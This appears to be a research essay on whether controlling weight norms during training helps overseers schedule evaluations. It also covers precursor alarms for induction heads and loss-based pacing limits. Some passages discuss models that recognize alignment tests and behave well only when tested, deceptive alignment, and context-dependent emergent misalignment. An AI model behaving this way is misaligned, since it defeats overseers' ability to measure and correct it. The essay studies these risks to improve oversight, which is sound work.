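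Norm control would help here if it spread the change over more steps. But if it did so by slowing down all of training, overseers could get the same benefit with less compute by testing more often. A fourfold slowdown quadruples the compute needed for the run up to that point, whereas testing every 250 steps instead of every 1,000 quadruples only the compute used for tests. Norm control has a distinct advantage only if it lengthens the change relative to the wait before it, and no one seems to have measured whether it does. If it speeds up training instead, a change that used to take 500 steps might take 125, and tests every 1,000 steps would usually miss it while it was happening.

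### What a smaller spread buys

A smaller spread in onset times helps overseers decide when to concentrate their tests during training. It doesn't affect the chance that testing at a fixed interval catches the change.

Suppose trial runs put the average onset at step 50,000 of a 100,000-step run, with a standard deviation of 5,000 steps. If the onsets follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall within two standard deviations of the average, between steps 40,000 and 60,000. Testing every 250 steps puts at least two tests inside a change that lasts 500 steps. Covering this window takes 80 tests, compared with 400 for the whole run. If the standard deviation were only 1,000 steps, 16 tests would be enough.

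These savings apply only to behaviors that someone expects and has already seen in trial runs. Overseers would have no predicted window for an unexpected behavior, so they would still need to test regularly throughout the run. There is also little evidence that norm control reduces the spread proportionally more than it shortens the wait, since Yıldırım's spherical networks showed no consistent fall in relative spread.

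### What norm control could offer

The best-supported benefit of steadier timing is fewer instabilities. When Lobacheva and colleagues held the weight norm of their image networks constant, the repeated collapses in training disappeared. Overseers would then have fewer sudden changes unrelated to new abilities to investigate. The benefit may be small for language models, because their typical training runs rarely show these repeated collapses.

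Norm control would also help overseers decide when to test. With a fixed norm, the effective learning rate follows the schedule, so overseers know in advance when updates will become larger or smaller. Lyle and colleagues' networks generalized soon after a planned increase in the learning rate, and a test just after the increase would have detected the change. But overseers would also need to test at other times, because some of Kodryan and colleagues' networks suddenly began to converge while both the total norm and the effective learning rate were constant.

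With a fixed norm, overseers could also space their tests by effective training time instead of by steps, and use the same spacing from one run to another. For example, they could test a Hyperball run whenever the learning rates since the last test add up to 10, which is every 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and every 10,000 steps at 0.001. If each change requires a fixed amount of effective training time, overseers would run the same number of tests during it at any learning rate.

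This schedule would make tests rarest after the learning rate begins to fall, but LLM-jp-4's scores rose quickly in that period, so overseers would need extra tests during the decay. They could get much of the benefit without fixing the norm, by recording it and calculating the effective learning rate as the run proceeds. Fixing the norm mainly helps them plan the tests in advance.

### What it could cost

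When a behavior appears earlier in training, overseers can have less time to react. At the lower learning rate, Yıldırım's spherical networks learned addition after 2,480 steps on average, compared with 54,160 for ordinary networks. With a test every 1,000 steps, overseers would have run about 54 tests before an ordinary network learned addition and two before a spherical one did. Testing the spherical network 22 times as often would make the number of tests about equal, but people would still have less time to interpret the results and decide what to do.

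A more gradual change is also of little use if the tests can't detect it. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap. A model that recognizes an alignment test may behave well in it and differently elsewhere. Barez and colleagues warn that standard safety measures based on behavior are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals.

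Gradual change could even mislead overseers in this situation. Suppose a model gradually becomes more willing to misbehave and also better at recognizing tests. Its misbehavior could then fall steadily in tests while rising elsewhere. Overseers would see gradual improvement, and more frequent checkpoints would only make the false trend more convincing.

Emergent misalignment can also be hard to detect, because some fine-tuned models misbehave only when a prompt resembles their training data. Overseers need to test models in the right context as well as at the right training step.

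### Predictable loss within a run and between generations

Norm control is most reliable for predicting loss, and some developers want to use loss to decide when to slow down. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. As *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a stated milestone.

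Norm control could make such a rule easier to apply. Liu and colleagues' scaling law predicts loss from the effective learning rate, so a developer could use it to estimate when a run will reach a limit and schedule a pause. Delayed acceleration would complicate this, since a model with a controlled norm can have learned more by mid-run than a developer would infer from its loss.

The larger problem is that models with the same pretraining loss can have very different abilities. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that a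 limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

A steady loss curve within each run also doesn't make progress steady from one model to the next. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examine the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After the trend changed in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months of progress at the new rate would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate.

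One explanation, which gw (2026) argues for in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that two years of research then took effect at once, along with computing power that had been available but unused. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributes most of the progress in that period to later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artifact. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI has acknowledged that the test set is small.

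If gw is right, the acceleration came from changes developers made between runs. Norm control acts within a run, so it can't smooth out such changes. An overseer might predict the current run's loss to within a few hundredths and still be unable to predict how good the next model will be.

### A fixed norm as a lost warning signal

In some networks, the weight norm is itself an early sign of a change in behavior, and holding the norm fixed removes that sign. Howe tested this on 466 grokking runs, including some where holding the norm fixed or making other changes shifted the onset of the ability by up to about 100-fold. An alarm counted as a forecast only if it came before the onset and was triggered by at most 5% of the runs that never acquired the ability.

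On handwritten digits, an alarm based on the norm worked in ordinary runs. When Howe calibrated it on those runs and applied it to the altered ones, its median warning time fell to zero. A forecaster that combined several signals had given 10,400 steps of warning in familiar conditions, about 60% of the delay, but it failed in the same way. It had learned to avoid false alarms by checking the norm, which no longer followed its usual course in the altered runs.

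A simpler probe of the network's internal representations still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning. Combining such a probe with known limits on the norm gave 12,400 steps of warning and missed no onsets. So a fixed norm doesn't rule out forecasting, but overseers who adopt norm control have to recheck every alarm they calibrated without it.

For modular arithmetic, no forecaster met the 5% limit. Some networks that never generalized showed more apparent progress than successful networks showed before generalizing. A measure of hidden progress can therefore be useless as an alarm even if it closely tracks every success.

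### Forecasting each run separately

Howe then tried to forecast when induction heads form in small language models. The first part of the circuit, an attention head that attends to the previous token, can serve as an early internal sign of the full ability.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings and different seeds on an artificial language with repeated passages. Onset was the point at which repetition lowered the loss by at least 2 in two consecutive tests. Another 15 models could not learn to use repetition, either because their data contained none or because they had only one layer.

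1. The alarm goes off when a score for attention to the previous token reaches 0.10.
2. Howe used 15 of the 30 successful runs to measure the usual gap between alarm and onset, which was about 975 steps.
3. The forecast is an interval 300 steps wide, from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. It should contain the onset in 90% of runs.
4. Howe fixed this rule before training new models with other settings, and scored it on them once.

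Across the 30 runs, the order of the alarm times closely matched the order of onset, with a correlation of 0.977. An alarm based on the best possible loss threshold matched it equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps. The change was already under way by then, so predictable loss would not have helped an overseer much here.

The last blind test in the table used a proportional interval instead of a fixed one.

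| Models | What differed from the first runs | Onsets inside the interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining runs of the first group | Seeds | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Second blind test | Different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Third blind test | Learning rate | 5 of 5 | None |

Howe also built a language designed to cause false alarms. Attention to the previous token is useful in this language even without repeated passages, so the precursor forms in models that can never develop induction heads. The alarm went off in all ten such models. When Howe also required the first signs of copying behavior at the same test, there were no false alarms, and the median warning time rose to 1,900 steps.

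The gap did not stay at 975 steps when the speed of training changed. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to onset, with a median of 84%. Howe therefore adopted a proportional rule, which predicts that onset will come at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm. We would expect a constant fraction if these settings speed up or slow down the whole process together.

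The proportional rule is more robust than the fixed interval but much less precise. In the first group of runs, onsets ranged from step 5,650 to step 7,400, a span of 1,750 steps. The fixed interval narrowed this to 300 steps. For an alarm at step 5,500, the proportional interval is 1,375 steps wide, which is not much narrower than the range across seeds. The proportional rule is most useful in new settings, where nobody knows the usual onset.

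Howe calls the false-alarm rate "certified" because the final version of the alarm did not go off for any of 33 models that could not acquire the ability. With so few models, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%. The study also covers only one ability, in small models, and researchers already understood that ability's precursor. Most abilities and dispositions that worry overseers have no known precursor. Developers of the largest models also have only one run to learn from, so they can't calibrate an alarm on 15 others like it.

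Howe's language-model experiments show that an overseer can forecast the onset of one ability without steadier timing. The experiments varied the learning rate, batch size, model width and language, but not norm control, so they don't show whether norm control would make the forecast better or worse.

### Norm control, denser tests or precursors

Testing more often is the simplest alternative, because it requires no theory of what determines when behavior changes and leaves the training run unchanged. Overseers can also save copies of the model often and test them only when needed. Suppose tests at steps 10,000 and 11,000 give different results, and overseers have saved a copy every 100 steps between them. They can locate the change to within 100 steps in at most four more tests by repeatedly testing the middle copy of the remaining range. They can then resume training from a copy made before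 the change.

This makes catching a change midway less important in ordinary pretraining, where a late discovery means redoing at most the steps since the last good copy. It matters more in reinforcement learning with access to tools, because a model can take harmful actions between two tests. It also matters if the change makes later tests less trustworthy, for example by making the model better at recognizing them. More frequent tests would not solve this second problem. More generally, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

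A precursor can reduce the amount of dense testing needed. If an alarm goes off at step 10,000, Howe's proportional rule puts the onset between steps 11,100 and 13,600. Testing this window every 250 steps takes about ten tests. Regular tests would have to continue in case the alarm misses a change, but they could be much further apart.

If the only goal is oversight, there is currently a stronger case for testing more often and tracking known precursors of behavior changes than for controlling the norm. A developer who already fixes the norm to improve training can still use the learning rate schedule to choose additional test times, as long as they recalibrate any alarms.

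Testing whether norm control adds anything to these methods would take little compute, since Howe ran the whole study on a single consumer graphics card. Researchers could repeat the first group of 45 models with the norm free and then held at several values, and measure how norm control affects the onset, the transition width and the spread between seeds. They could also check whether the precursor still appears about 84% of the way to the onset. If it appeared much closer to the onset at a fixed norm, norm control would shorten the warning even if it made the onset more regular.
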